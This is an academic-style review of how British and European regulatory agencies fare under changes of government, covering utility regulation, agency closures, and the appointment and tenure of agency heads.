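The tax bypassed every safeguard in the licences. Because it amended no licence, it needed neither the companies' consent nor a reference to the Commission, and it required no action by a regulator. The network companies could not simply add it to customers' bills, because their price caps were already fixed. Many of the shareholders who bore the tax had bought their shares from investors who had already made the early gains.

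Yet the windfall tax may have made the regulators' independence more secure. Public anger about the companies' profits gave the Labour government an obvious reason to interfere with price controls, but ministers could now say they had dealt with those profits. They had also promised to levy the tax only once. If the government had instead forced regulators to cut prices, it would have found it much harder to convince investors that it would not do so again.

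### Rewriting the rules

Labour had planned to use the Utilities Act 2000 to reform the regulation of telecommunications, water, gas and electricity together, but it dropped telecommunications and water from the bill after companies objected. The Act replaced the separate directors general for gas and electricity with a board, which runs the regulator now called Ofgem. It made protecting consumers the regulator's principal objective. Previously, one of the regulator's main duties had been to make sure that companies could finance their work, but now it only had to take this into account. The Act also allowed Ofgem to fine companies up to a tenth of their turnover.

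The Act also weakened the companies' control over their licences. Ofgem could now change the standard conditions that many licences shared unless a set proportion of the licence holders objected, so a single company could no longer insist on a reference. Spiller and Vogelsang had identified this weak point, and an ordinary majority in Parliament was enough to exploit it.

Later governments went further. In 2003 Labour abolished Oftel and gave its work to a larger regulator, Ofcom, under a law that replaced individual telecoms licences with general rules. In 2011 the Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition, carrying out a European directive, let Ofgem amend energy licences without the companies' consent, and in 2021 a Conservative government gave the water regulator, Ofwat, a similar power. Companies in all three industries can appeal, but regulators no longer need their agreement, a requirement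 on which much of Levy and Spiller's account depended.

Investors seem to have tolerated the changes because they could still appeal to an expert body, which protected them from arbitrary decisions. This fits Levy and Spiller's broader finding that many regulatory procedures can work as long as something restrains officials from acting arbitrarily. The changes also gave the regulators more power. In *National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings*, Rangoni and Thatcher (2022) studied telecommunications and electricity in five European countries from 2000 to 2020 and found that governments rarely took powers away from regulators in Britain.

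Ministers could still threaten regulators with legislation. In October 2001 the transport secretary, Stephen Byers, decided to let Railtrack, the privatised owner of the rail network, go into administration, a form of insolvency. The rail regulator, Tom Winsor, could raise the company's income by reviewing its charges. Winsor later told a committee of MPs that Byers had been ready to rush through a law putting the regulator under ministers' control if Winsor tried to do so. Railtrack went into administration, the government never introduced the bill, and Winsor stayed in office until 2004.

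### The energy price cap

The Conservatives, who had founded the regulators, made the most direct intervention in prices. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority estimated that households were paying energy suppliers about £1.4 billion a year too much, but a majority of its panel wanted a price cap only for customers with prepayment meters. Under Theresa May, the party promised a much wider cap in 2017, four years after attacking Labour for proposing a price freeze.

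Ofgem could have tried to impose a wide cap by amending suppliers' licences, but the suppliers could then have appealed to the CMA, which had just decided against such a cap. The Domestic Gas and Electricity (Tariff Cap) Act 2018 ordered Ofgem to put a cap on default tariffs into the licences and left suppliers with no appeal to the CMA. Suppliers could still ask a court to review whether Ofgem had followed the law, but the court could not question whether there should be a cap. In 2019 British Gas won such a case over the way Ofgem had calculated the first cap.

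Parliament had thus overridden the judgement of both the regulator and the competition authority. But it left Ofgem to set the cap's level, and told it to consider whether efficient suppliers could finance their business. The cap was due to end in 2023 at the latest, but Parliament removed that limit in 2022.

The cap applied to the companies that sell energy to households. These suppliers own few pipes or cables and can leave the market fairly easily. The network companies, whose money is tied up in pipes and cables, kept their usual price reviews and appeals. This roughly fits the argument about reassuring investors, since a government has most to lose by frightening those whose money it will need again. A simpler explanation is that voters were angry about the bills that suppliers sent them.

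### Ofwat in December 2026

Ofwat has regulated the water companies of England and Wales since their privatisation in 1989. In July 2025 an independent commission under Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recommended replacing it with a merged regulator. The Labour government agreed and published a white paper on the reforms in January 2026.

At the beginning of December 2026, water reform was still a plan. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026), published on 4 November, expects a transition plan to come before any bill. Ministers had promised the bill for 2026, but on 25 November the Cabinet Office's *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* (2026) postponed it until "next year". A week later, the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*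 complained that the government had published nothing and announced the party's own bill to replace Ofwat with a Clean Water Authority. Opposition MPs' bills almost never become law, so Ofwat keeps its statute and powers. In September, Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026) reported that Ofwat had provisionally approved up to £3.4 billion of extra investment.

Pollution, rising bills and the near-collapse of Thames Water, the largest water company, had left Ofwat with few defenders in any party, so the plan to abolish it has little to do with a new government undoing its opponents' work. Under the white paper's proposals, the new body would continue economic regulation. The committee tentatively supports the plan but wants a say in the choice of the new regulator's chair and chief executive. It also reports that ministers may seek powers to amend the water statutes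 themselves, and wants those powers to be narrow.

A more fundamental change may come from the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wants more public control of utilities. The Cabinet Office announced in November that ministers would move powers from "non-departmental public bodies" into their own departments. Ofwat and Ofgem are not formally bodies of that kind, so it is unclear whether the announcement covers them.

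Burnham's government also intends to repeal a barrier to renationalisation that the Conservatives wrote into statute at privatisation. According to Business Quarter, the law caps the state's stake in each large water company in England, at a level below 3 per cent in every case. The barrier has lasted for 37 years, but no government in that time seriously wanted to buy the shares, and an ordinary majority can remove it.

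### Owners and agencies

Private ownership of the utilities has been more secure since privatisation than the agencies that regulate them. Governments have replaced Oftel and the original gas and electricity regulators, and have decided to replace Ofwat. BT and most of the energy and water networks are still privately owned. When ministers brought the operation of the electricity system into public ownership in 2024, they paid National Grid £630 million for it.

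Britain's earlier private utilities had a similar history. Spiller and Vogelsang found that Parliament often rewrote these companies' regulation in the century before the post-war nationalisations. Their licences protected them from small changes, but not when technology changed a great deal, as it did in electricity in 1926. Even then, Parliament usually compensated the owners with generous transitional rights. Spiller and Vogelsang could not tell whether it did so because of an unwritten constitutional rule or because of the politics of the time.

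Property rights are not entrenched in Britain either. Parliament can tax profits that companies have already made, as it did in 1997. The European Court of Human Rights requires compensation for nationalised property, but in 1986 it upheld compensation that the owners of aircraft and shipbuilding companies, nationalised by Labour in 1977, thought far too low. Shareholders' main protection is the cost of nationalisation. In Gopal (2026), *Renationalising the water industry*, the objection to full public ownership is that the state could not afford it, and Burnham's ministers still expect private investors to pay for new pipes and reservoirs. Mahmood (2026), in *Andy Burnham looks at changing insolvency laws*, reports that the government was considering another way to take public control of companies such as Thames Water, using the rules on insolvency. This would be attractive partly because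 an insolvent company's shares are worth very little.

One country's history cannot show how much the safeguards of 1984 contributed to this. The Conservatives governed for thirteen years after the sale of BT, and by the time Labour replaced them, it had given up the policy the Conservatives feared. European law required member states to have independent regulators for telecommunications and later for energy, which limited what British ministers could do until Brexit. If Labour had won in 1987 on its old programme, the licences might have delayed it for a year or two, or it might have legislated to override them in its first session.

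The licence procedure protected BT from Oftel as well as from ministers, and companies used it to defend their revenue. They had no particular interest in the regulator's survival, and when governments reorganised the agencies, investors mainly wanted to know whether they could still appeal. The regulators still had some indirect protection, because ministers who needed private money also needed someone other than themselves to set prices. An agency that mainly stops companies from doing profitable things would not have that protection, and the companies might well welcome its abolition.

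## How long British agencies survive changes of government

The need for private investment gave Britain's utility regulators some protection, but most British public bodies have no such protection. They advise on illegal drugs, award arts grants or license the firms that supply farm workers, and a minister can close one without alarming investors. Some were created without a statute, and a new majority can repeal the statutes behind the rest. If Moe and Caldwell were right about Westminster systems, many of these bodies should be closed when the government changes.

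In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, and 420 of them came to an end. They expected governments to close agencies that politically distant predecessors had founded, and expected the effect to be large, but they found no sign of it.

### Counting closures

An arm's-length body performs a public function without day-to-day direction from ministers. Nearly half of Greasley and Hanretty's yearly observations are of advisory committees, which have few staff and rarely a budget. Most of the rest are of executive bodies, such as the Arts Council, and non-ministerial departments, such as Ofgem and Ofwat. A board or a director general, rather than a minister, runs each non-ministerial department.

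Britain has no official list of closed agencies, so Greasley and Hanretty worked from government directories. They treated a body as closed if it was missing from two consecutive editions, and then looked for confirmation in parliamentary debates and newspapers. They also counted mergers, splits and replacements as closures. For example, the Apple and Pear Research Council counted as closed when the Horticultural Development Council took over its work in 2003. Their reason for this broad definition is that outsiders trust a particular agency with a particular record, and a new body has to earn that trust again even if its legal duties are the same.

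The definition suits a study of credibility, but it means many of the 420 closures were not attacks on an agency. The body with the highest predicted risk was Eastern Electricity Board plc, a publicly owned company that lasted one year before the Conservatives completed its privatisation.

### Measuring the yearly risk

Some agencies were still open in 2008, so their full lifespans were not yet known. One that opened in 2003, for example, had lasted five years but could last longer. Leaving such agencies out, or treating them as if they had closed in 2008, would make lifespans look too short. Researchers therefore use survival analysis, in which they take all the agencies that reached a given age and calculate the share that closed at that age. They count agencies that are still open only for the years those agencies have survived.

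Statisticians call this yearly risk the hazard. Greasley and Hanretty used a standard model in which

hazard at age t = h(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Here h(t) is a baseline risk that can rise or fall freely with age, each x is a characteristic of the agency or the government, and each b is that characteristic's estimated effect. The hazard ratio is exp(b). A ratio of 0.5 means the characteristic halves the yearly risk, 1 means it makes no difference, and 2 means it doubles the risk.

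The 723 agencies were open for a total of 5,713 years, and their average risk of closing was about 7.4 per cent a year. An agency facing this risk every year would have a 47 per cent chance of lasting ten years. With half the risk, its chance would be 69 per cent.

| Comparison | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators against representative bodies | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Bodies meant to guarantee fair decisions against representative bodies | 0.73 | 0.52 to 1.04 |
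| Expert bodies against representative bodies | 0.76 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Executive bodies and non-ministerial departments against advisory committees | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.70 |
| Government further from the founding government | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| Government further to the right, at average public debt | 1.19 | 1.06 to 1.32 |

(The intervals in the table come from exponentiating the intervals for b. The article prints different ones for the ratios, apparently by mistake. For regulators it gives 0.10 to 0.91, although b lies between −1.089 and −0.284, which makes the ratio 0.34 to 0.75.)

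Representative bodies, such as consumer councils, speak for a group of citizens or users. Regulators faced about half the yearly risk of termination that these bodies did, which fits the idea that governments are reluctant to break a promise to the people who rely on a regulator. But the estimates for regulators, expert bodies and bodies meant to guarantee fairness overlap, so the data do not establish that regulators outlast all other agencies. Classifying the agencies was also partly a matter of judgement. Greasley and Hanretty sorted them separately, agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest together.

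An agency's legal form made a similar difference. Multiplying the two ratios puts the yearly risk of termination for a regulator set up as a non-ministerial department at about 27 per cent of the risk for a representative advisory committee.

### No effect of distance

The ratio for political distance is 1.001 per standard deviation (about 8.5 points), which is almost exactly no effect. Political distance is the gap between the left-right scores of the government that founded an agency and the government in office. Greasley and Hanretty took these scores, which ranged from 9 to 52 over the period, from a computer analysis of each government's budget speeches.

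The interval allows for a yearly risk up to about 26 per cent higher with a gap of 17 points than with no gap. *Agency termination in the UK* (O'Leary 2015) reports that Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis estimated that an American agency's risk rises by 60 per cent when its founders' opponents control both the presidency and Congress. The British data rule out an effect of that size for ordinary gaps, but not for the widest gap in the sample, 43 points, where the upper limit is about 80 per cent.

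A more serious limitation is that the party in power changed only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997. All the other variation in distance comes from governments of the same party moving left or right. Labour had given up its most radical disagreements with the Conservatives by 1997. None of the agencies it founded after that faced a Conservative government before the data end. Budget speeches may also be a poor guide to what a government thinks of a broadcasting or lottery regulator.

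The present government's views on the size of the state affected closures, but its political distance from an agency's founders did not. Governments further to the right closed more agencies of every origin when public debt was below about 43 per cent of national income. The estimated difference disappears at that point, and at higher levels of debt, left-wing governments closed more.

### Three explanations for survival

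Greasley and Hanretty offer three possible reasons why distance made no difference. One is that British governments may not design agencies to favour their own side. American legislators often do, because they expect the design to last. A minister who expects to be able to change the rules later has less reason to build a bias into them, so the next government has less to undo. The utility regulators, which the Conservatives designed mainly to attract buyers, partly fit this explanation.

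Another possible reason is the mutual restraint that de Figueiredo modelled, which is easiest to sustain when both parties have similar electoral prospects. Labour won landslides in 1997 and 2001 and had little to fear from the Conservatives for years. If fear of retaliation had been protecting agencies, it should have stopped protecting them during that period.

The remaining explanation is that agencies adapt. Greasley and Hanretty cite research by Anthony Bertelli suggesting that governments keep some control over existing agencies by changing what those agencies have to report. New ministers have little reason to close an agency that gives them enough of what they want.

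An agency may survive because rivals leave it alone, which preserves its independence, or because it does as ministers wish, which suggests it has lost some. The closure records look the same in both cases, so survival figures alone don't show whether an agency is independent. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that an arm's-length agency makes it harder, but not impossible, for ministers to break a promise.

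Francis Maude, the Conservative minister who ran the 2010 review of public bodies, suggested a simpler reason why agencies survive to a committee of MPs. A member had pointed out that parties in opposition promise to cut the number of these bodies and then fail to do it. According to UK Parliament, Maude said ministers find it convenient to have some things done without taking direct responsibility for them. This is useful to a new government whoever set up the agency.

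Labour did close some agencies that the Conservatives had created. John Major's government set up Oflot, the lottery regulator, in 1993. By 1998 a parliamentary committee had criticised its director general, who then resigned after a libel case between two competitors for the lottery licence. The new Labour government wanted a stronger regulator and said it then favoured a non-profit operator, so it replaced Oflot with a commission. Greasley and Hanretty count this as closure by an unfriendly majority, but a friendly one might well have done the same after such a scandal.

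### Ministers against their predecessors

*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, but it covers a different kind of body, the executive agency, between 1989 and 2012. It finds that ministers tried to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on government funding had some protection.

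Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies. Matthew Gill told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that an executive agency is institutionally separate but still part of its department, whereas a non-departmental public body is a legal person in its own right. Ministers can generally set up or close an executive agency without legislation. These agencies exist to deliver services such as driver licensing efficiently, so closing one seldom breaks a promise of independence. Margaret Thatcher's government began creating them in 1988. At the programme's height they employed nearly eight in ten civil servants, but according to Talbot and Talbot's *One step forward, two steps back*, the share later fell below one in four.

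The two studies also measured political change differently. James and colleagues looked at changes of government, prime minister and departmental minister, and at whether the politicians overseeing an agency were the ones who had set it up. By that standard, a reshuffle can put an agency at risk even if the party and its policies stay the same, because an ambitious minister may be just as keen to replace a party colleague's creation as an opponent's. A reshuffle would make little difference to Greasley and Hanretty's measure, in which two Labour ministers under the same budget policy are equally close to an agency's founders.

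The findings are therefore compatible. Ministers may replace what their predecessors built for reasons that have little to do with left and right, and do so most often where the law makes it easiest. Legal form probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Greasley and Hanretty's sample includes hundreds of advisory committees that are also easy to close. The studies also cover different years, and only James and colleagues' data include the change of government in 2010. Applying James and colleagues' measures of ministerial turnover to Greasley and Hanretty's agencies would help separate these explanations.

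*Political time in public bureaucracies* compares more than 17,000 units within ministries in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Norway from 1980 to 2013. A cabinet's ideological turnover and extremism were the most significant predictors of how long a unit lasted. The comparison does not include Britain, but the result is a reason not to assume that a body inside a ministry will last as long as one outside it.

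### The cull of 2010

The coalition's 2010 review covered 901 public bodies, hundreds of them founded by Labour, and led to the Public Bodies Act 2011. The House of Lords made the government narrow the bill before passing it. Ministers had wanted to list about 150 more bodies that they might change later, which would have left all of them under threat. They withdrew that list and gave up their plan to abolish the Youth Justice Board, which Labour had created in 1998. The Lords could only have delayed the bill, but a government in a hurry had reason to compromise to avoid delay.

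O'Leary used data on 618 of the bodies to test whether the coalition had singled out those founded under Labour. The odds of being marked for removal are the chance that the review marked a body for removal divided by the chance that it did not. These odds were 1.19 times as high for bodies founded under Labour as for those founded under the Conservatives, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.97. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval includes odds nearly twice as high for Labour's bodies.

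O'Leary's model also controls for a body's age, which may hide part of any partisan effect. Labour had founded 394 of the 901 bodies since 1997, so its bodies were mostly younger than those founded by the Conservatives. Younger bodies were slightly less likely to survive. If ministers had set out to abolish bodies their opponents had recently founded, some of that would appear in the model as an effect of age.

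The effect was much clearer for advisory committees, whose odds of removal were 4.8 times those of other bodies. O'Leary attributes this to how easy they were to close. Few people would protest at the end of the Advisory Committee on Packaging, and a department could often keep the same experts on as an informal panel. Ministers could therefore announce many closures without losing much, although the closures would also save little. About 65 per cent of the bodies due for abolition had no separate budget. The National Audit Office put the cost of the whole programme at more than £830 million, about double the government's first estimate.

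The coalition's criteria favoured bodies whose work required independence. To survive, a body was supposed to do precise technical work, make impartial decisions about public money, or establish facts without political interference. A committee of MPs found that departments had applied these tests inconsistently, and in some cases perhaps not at all. But the criteria resemble the reasons Greasley and Hanretty give for delegating. A government of the right that wanted fewer public bodies still accepted in principle that ministers should not make some decisions.

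O'Leary's results come from a list of what ministers intended to do, which they later revised. For example, they had planned to keep 35 probation trusts but then decided to abolish them. The review also left out the Bank of England, the Food Standards Agency and the Financial Services Authority. O'Leary counted most mergers as survival, while Greasley and Hanretty counted them as closure. Such differences are common. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, quoted in Libgober (2023), compare researchers in this field to doctors at an autopsy who disagree about the cause of death and about whether the patient is dead.

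Anthony Bertelli and Andrew Sinclair also studied the cull, in *Democratic Accountability and the Politics of Mass Administrative Reorganization*. They argue that governments face different incentives when they reorganise many agencies at once than when they deal with them one at a time. O'Leary's figures suggest one of these incentives. A minister who closes a single agency has to defend that decision, but in a cull the headlines report the total, and closing a wine-buying committee adds as much to it as closing a regulator. The coalition's choices are therefore a poor guide to how a government would treat one prominent agency it disliked.

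### Closures up to 2026

The cull had a lasting effect on advisory committees. Their number fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 in 2022, according to the Institute for Government's *Abolishing public bodies* (2023). The report also found significant falls in the number of executive agencies and executive bodies. The table lists some of the larger bodies that governments have closed, merged or decided to close since 2010.

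| Body | Founded under | Closed, or due to close, under |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Fair Trading | Conservatives, 1973 | Coalition, merged 2014 |
| Audit Commission | Conservatives, 1983 | Coalition, 2015 |
| Regional development agencies | Labour, from 1999 | Coalition, 2012 |
| UK Border Agency | Labour, 2008 | Coalition, 2013 |
| Office of Tax Simplification | Coalition, 2010 | Conservatives, 2023 |
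| Public Health England | Coalition, 2013 | Conservatives, 2021 |
| Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority | Labour, 2005 | Labour, under a 2025 Act |
| Valuation Office Agency | Conservatives, 1991 | Labour, announced 2025 |
| NHS England | Coalition, 2012 | Labour, announced 2025 |
| Payment Systems Regulator | Coalition, under a 2013 Act | Labour, bill published by August 2026 |

In half of these cases, the party that founded the body, or led the coalition that did, was also in power when the government decided to end it. The list is a selection, so it can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that governments do abolish bodies their own side created. The gangmasters' regulator, under its earlier name, had one of the lowest predicted risks in Greasley and Hanretty's data, partly because it was a regulator under a Labour government. A later Labour government legislated to move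 its work into a new Fair Work Agency.

Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'* reports that the Institute for Government considered the Audit Commission, Public Health England and the UK Border Agency prime examples of bodies that ministers scrapped without properly understanding what those bodies did and why.

In April 2025 the Labour government elected in 2024 announced a new review of every arm's-length body, and the review was still under way that September, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). By then the government had also announced the end of NHS England and the Valuation Office Agency. A minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Arm's-length Bodies* boasted of moving faster than the previous government.

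The details suggest that Labour had motives other than partisan revenge for targeting the three bodies in the table created under Conservative or coalition governments. The coalition set up NHS England to keep ministers out of the daily running of the health service. Taking its work back into the health department ends that separation, but a Conservative government had already given ministers more power to direct NHS England in 2022. The Valuation Office Agency is an executive agency, the kind of body that ministers have always found easiest to reorganise.

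The Payment Systems Regulator oversees the networks that carry card payments and bank transfers. In September 2025 the government proposed to abolish it and give its work to the Financial Conduct Authority, according to *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* (2026). The coalition's reforms created the Authority. The government also planned to keep the system for deciding which payment networks to regulate and not to extend the payments rules to new kinds of firm, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on consolidating payment services regulation* (2025). Labour therefore planned to remove the organisation but keep most of the policy it had inherited.

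By August 2026, some of the Payment Systems Regulator's staff had transferred to the Financial Conduct Authority and were doing the regulator's work there, although the provisions to abolish the regulator were still only in the Financial Services and Markets Bill. Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes the move as part of a phased transition. Until repeal, a directory of public bodies would still list the regulator separately.

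### Agencies that survive in a weaker form

The Payment Systems Regulator will count as a closure even though most of its rules will remain in force. The Food Standards Agency illustrates the opposite error, because it counts as a survivor despite losing some of its responsibilities. Labour set it up in 2000, after a decade of food scares, to take food safety away from a ministry that also promoted farming. It soon showed some independence by refusing to support ministers' claims about the health benefits of organic food.

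After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the coalition was considering abolishing the Food Standards Agency. The coalition kept the agency but moved responsibility for food authenticity and for food labelling, on which the agency had opposed retailers, back to ministers' departments. In 2013, ready meals sold as beef were found to contain horse meat. The National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes. A table of survival times does not show this loss of responsibilities, because the agency itself survived.

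*Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform* (Dommett and Skelcher, 2014) found that British agencies' fate also depended on how they defended themselves against threats of closure. Some strategies, such as winning allies outside government, may protect an agency's independence, while others may consist of giving ministers what they want.

Compliance of that kind leaves almost no trace. If a regulator drops an investigation because it expects ministers to object, no statute changes and the regulator is still listed in directories. Ministers can also remove an agency's head without abolishing the agency. To detect such effects, researchers would have to follow budgets, powers and decisions through a change of government, and check whether agencies became more lenient towards the new ministers' allies or stopped taking up subjects those ministers disliked.

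## Why agencies are made independent, and who is appointed to them

Researchers have compared agencies within one country, read the parliamentary debates about creating them, and followed the careers of the people in charge to learn why politicians made agencies independent and how they treated them afterwards. Records of closures show little about either question. In France, political uncertainty did not explain agencies' independence well, though the main study could easily have missed any effect.

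### Thirty-three French authorities

Agencies in one country share a constitution, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Elgie and McMenamin (2004), in *Credible commitment, political uncertainty, or policy complexity?*, scored 33 French independent administrative authorities for independence. Half of each score covers the terms, appointment and dismissal of the head and board. The other half counts how many of five powers the authority has, such as issuing licences or imposing sanctions. The telecommunications and broadcasting regulators scored highest, at 0.87, and the Cinema Ombudsman lowest, at 0.17.

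Elgie and McMenamin tested three motives for making authorities independent. If governments wanted to make credible commitments, authorities should be more independent where they regulate a newly opened market, or where there were few veto players when they were created. If governments needed help with complex policy, authorities should be more independent where the law reserves more board seats for experts. The third motive was political uncertainty, which they measured by combining three facts about when an authority was created: how soon the next election was due, how many elections there had been in the previous ten years, and how often power had passed between left and right.

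Regulating a market made the most difference. The coefficients imply that a typical authority with no seats reserved for experts or interest groups would score about 0.40 if it had nothing to do with markets and about 0.65 if it regulated one. Reserving every seat for experts would raise the 0.40 to about 0.61, though this estimate is much less certain. Neither political uncertainty nor the number of veto players had a detectable effect.

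The estimate for political uncertainty is very imprecise, however. Within its margin of error, the effect of moving from the least to the most uncertain moment could be almost as large as that of regulating a market, in either direction. The uncertainty scores are also doubtful, because Elgie and McMenamin give the telecommunications regulator 0.77 in a worked example but 0.12 in their table.

The result for markets has a weakness too, because powers make up half of the index. Only three authorities had all five powers, and all were market regulators. Governments may have given market regulators more powers because their work required it, without protecting these regulators any better from politicians.

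Elgie and McMenamin suspected that politicians worry about their successors only when voters care about the subject being regulated. To gauge voters' interest, they counted the words in *Le Monde* articles whose headlines named each authority. The broadcasting regulator averaged 209 words a month and the data protection authority 46, while the other 31 averaged about four. With so few prominent cases, they could not test the idea statistically.

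The history of France's broadcasting regulator fits the political uncertainty explanation well. Elgie's *Why Do Governments Delegate Authority to Quasi-Autonomous Agencies?* begins its account with a regulator that the Socialists created in 1982. The right abolished it in 1986 and set up its own, which the Socialists replaced in 1989. Under the Socialists' second plan, the president of the republic and the presidents of the two parliamentary chambers would each choose two of the six board members. Socialists held two of those three offices, and the opposition repeatedly accused them of trying to secure a lasting majority on the board. France had three broadcasting regulators in seven years because each new majority could abolish the one its predecessor had created.

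Ten years later, when the National Assembly debated a regulator for electricity, nobody made that accusation, although politicians would also choose most of its board. The minister called the regulator indispensable to making the opening of the market credible, and a European directive required the wider reform. Elgie also found that governments created six of 31 authorities in the year before a scheduled parliamentary election, which is about what chance would predict, since parliaments lasted five years. This counts against the idea that governments create authorities at the last minute to bind their successors, but a government can fear defeat long before its final year.

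Elgie found that the need for credible commitment and pressure from European law were the best supported explanations for the electricity regulator's independence. Neither depends on who is likely to win the next election. Fear of their successors may still have influenced how French governments chose board members, but comparing statutes would not reveal this.

### Party ties and early departures

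A government that creates an agency to reassure investors can still fill it with party colleagues. In *Regulation after delegation*, Thatcher (2002) checked how often governments did this when appointing senior regulators of competition, utilities, media and financial markets in four countries between 1990 and 2001.

| | Britain | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly linked to a party | 0 of 33 | 21 of 46 | 5 of 13 | 30 of 41 |
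| Held or stood for public office | 1 of 33 | 4 of 46 | 2 of 13 | 13 of 41 |
| Resigned before the end of a term | 5 of 33 | 6 of 46 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 41 |

(The British regulator who had stood for office did so in the 1950s and had no public link to a party by the 1970s.)

No government formally dismissed any of these regulators. The average tenure of senior members of the competition authorities ranged from 5.3 years in Italy to 7.7 in Germany, much longer than ministers usually serve. German ministers could overturn the competition authority's merger bans, but did so only six times between 1973 and 2000. Except in Italy, politicians made little use of their formal powers over regulators.

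Thatcher could not reliably separate forced resignations from voluntary ones, so the table counts both. It also does not capture regulators' private political sympathies, or show which regulators kept their jobs by doing what ministers wanted. *The third force?*, a later paper by Thatcher on the same countries and years, offers two explanations for the politicians' restraint. They may have had other means of control and so not needed the formal ones, or they may have decided that the benefits of independent regulators outweighed the loss of control. The agencies would have had little real independence in the first case and a good deal in the second.

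Relations between politicians and regulators became more hostile afterwards. Rangoni and Thatcher describe politicians publicly questioning whether regulators should have their powers at all, especially in sensitive fields such as energy and communications.

### Does a protective statute protect anyone?

Hanretty and Koop studied 321 chief executives of 87 agencies in seventeen West European countries, using two measures borrowed from research on central banks. Turnover is the average number of changes of chief executive per year, so an agency whose heads last five years on average has a turnover of 0.2. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of chief executive. An agency that changed its chief executive soon after two out of eight changes of government would score 0.25. Hanretty and Koop count low scores on both measures as independence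 in practice.

Agencies with more formal independence were less vulnerable to having their chief executive replaced after a change of government. On average, 9 per cent of changes of government were followed by a new chief executive. This share was about four percentage points lower with an increase of one standard deviation in formal independence, and also with one additional veto player. It was about eight points lower with an increase of one standard deviation in a World Bank index of the rule of law, which is roughly the difference between Spain and Britain.

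Gilardi found that regulators had more formal independence where there were few veto players. Hanretty and Koop later found that, for a given level of formal independence, the heads of regulators were more secure in their posts where there were many. Governments that face few veto players may therefore write the strongest protections and also be the best able to get round them.

The evidence that formal independence affects independence in practice is weaker than the evidence for the rule of law. Formal independence and independence in practice were almost uncorrelated (0.03), and a relationship appeared only once Hanretty and Koop allowed for other differences between countries. In *Credibility vs. Control*, Ennser-Jedenastik found that agencies tended to have more formal independence where the rule of law was weaker. If governments write stronger protections where interference is more likely,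 a simple comparison would hide any effect of those protections. But the effect Hanretty and Koop found also weakened slightly, and was no longer significant at the usual threshold, when they looked for departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six.

Hanretty and Koop's measures also have limitations. Steen Gade, the head of Denmark's environment agency, resigned two years after a centre-right government took office because he believed it wanted to deprive environmental work of money. The vulnerability score doesn't count his resignation because it fell outside the six-month window. Long service is also ambiguous, because a head may last for decades by being obedient. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 chief executives who had served for twelve years or more. They thought eighteen were unlikely to have been obedient because their agencies had never lost a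 head soon after a change of government, but an obedient head would also survive such changes.

### Protected heads and loyal heads

Ennser-Jedenastik examined whether agency heads linked to an opposition party lost their jobs sooner than heads without party ties, and whether strict rules on appointment and dismissal protected them. The data covered the careers of about 300 heads of 100 agencies in sixteen countries between 2000 and 2013. Heads were counted as having party ties if they had, for example, held political office, stood for election, worked for party politicians or joined a party.

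In an agency with average independence, a head with opposition ties was 3.8 times as likely to leave one year after appointment as a head with no party ties. The ratio fell to 2.3 after two years and 1.7 after three, and by the fifth year there was no detectable difference. In the more independent agencies, which employed over a third of the heads, those with opposition ties were not detectably more likely to leave even after one year. Heads with ties to a governing party had no clear advantage over those with no party ties, so governments seem to have removed opponents more than they protected allies.

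Strict rules therefore appear to protect the agency heads who most need protection, but the evidence comes from few cases. Only 32 heads in the less independent agencies had opposition ties in the first year. Opposition ties had no significant overall effect once other influences were taken into account, and the penalty appeared only in a model where it could vary with independence and time. The study also counts most voluntary resignations as removals, and it cannot measure how well anyone did the job.

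A head whom ministers cannot easily remove is worth choosing carefully. Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 senior appointments between 1996 and 2013 and found that people with ties to a governing party were much more likely to get the job where the agency had more legal independence. The proposed explanation is that ministers who cannot give an agency orders want someone in charge who already agrees with them. (The smaller study of 300 heads had found no clear pattern of this kind in who got the job.)

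Together, the two results suggest that a government that fears defeat can bind its successors by appointing an ally whom the dismissal rules will keep in office after the election. One would expect this from Moe's argument. The agency would score high on an index of formal independence, even though an opponent of the new government would control it. The arrangement lasts only until the ally's term ends or the new majority changes the rules.

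### Waiting for a vacancy

A new government may gain control of a regulator's board just by waiting for members' terms to end, as the invented Grid Commission illustrates. Its five members serve single seven-year terms, and its founders lost office four years after it opened. If all five members started on the first day, their terms end three years after the election, and the new government chooses the entire board. If the founders had staggered the terms evenly, a seat would fall vacant about every seventeen months, and the new government would fill its third seat, gaining a majority, between about 2.8 and 4.2 years after taking office. Staggering keeps some of the founders' choices on the board for longer, but a government that lasts a full five-year term still appoints a majority.

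Refusing to reappoint someone is easier still, because ministers don't need a reason that would stand up in court. Hanretty and Koop found that this was by far the most common way for governments to impose their direction on an agency. Britain's Labour government, elected in 1997, waited three years and then declined to reappoint Bridgeman, the head of the Office of Fair Trading. The *Financial Times* reported a view that he had really lost the job for refusing politically inspired demands for inquiries, though others thought he was not up to the job. Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the head of the competition authority, who had clashed with ministers over action against former state-owned utilities.

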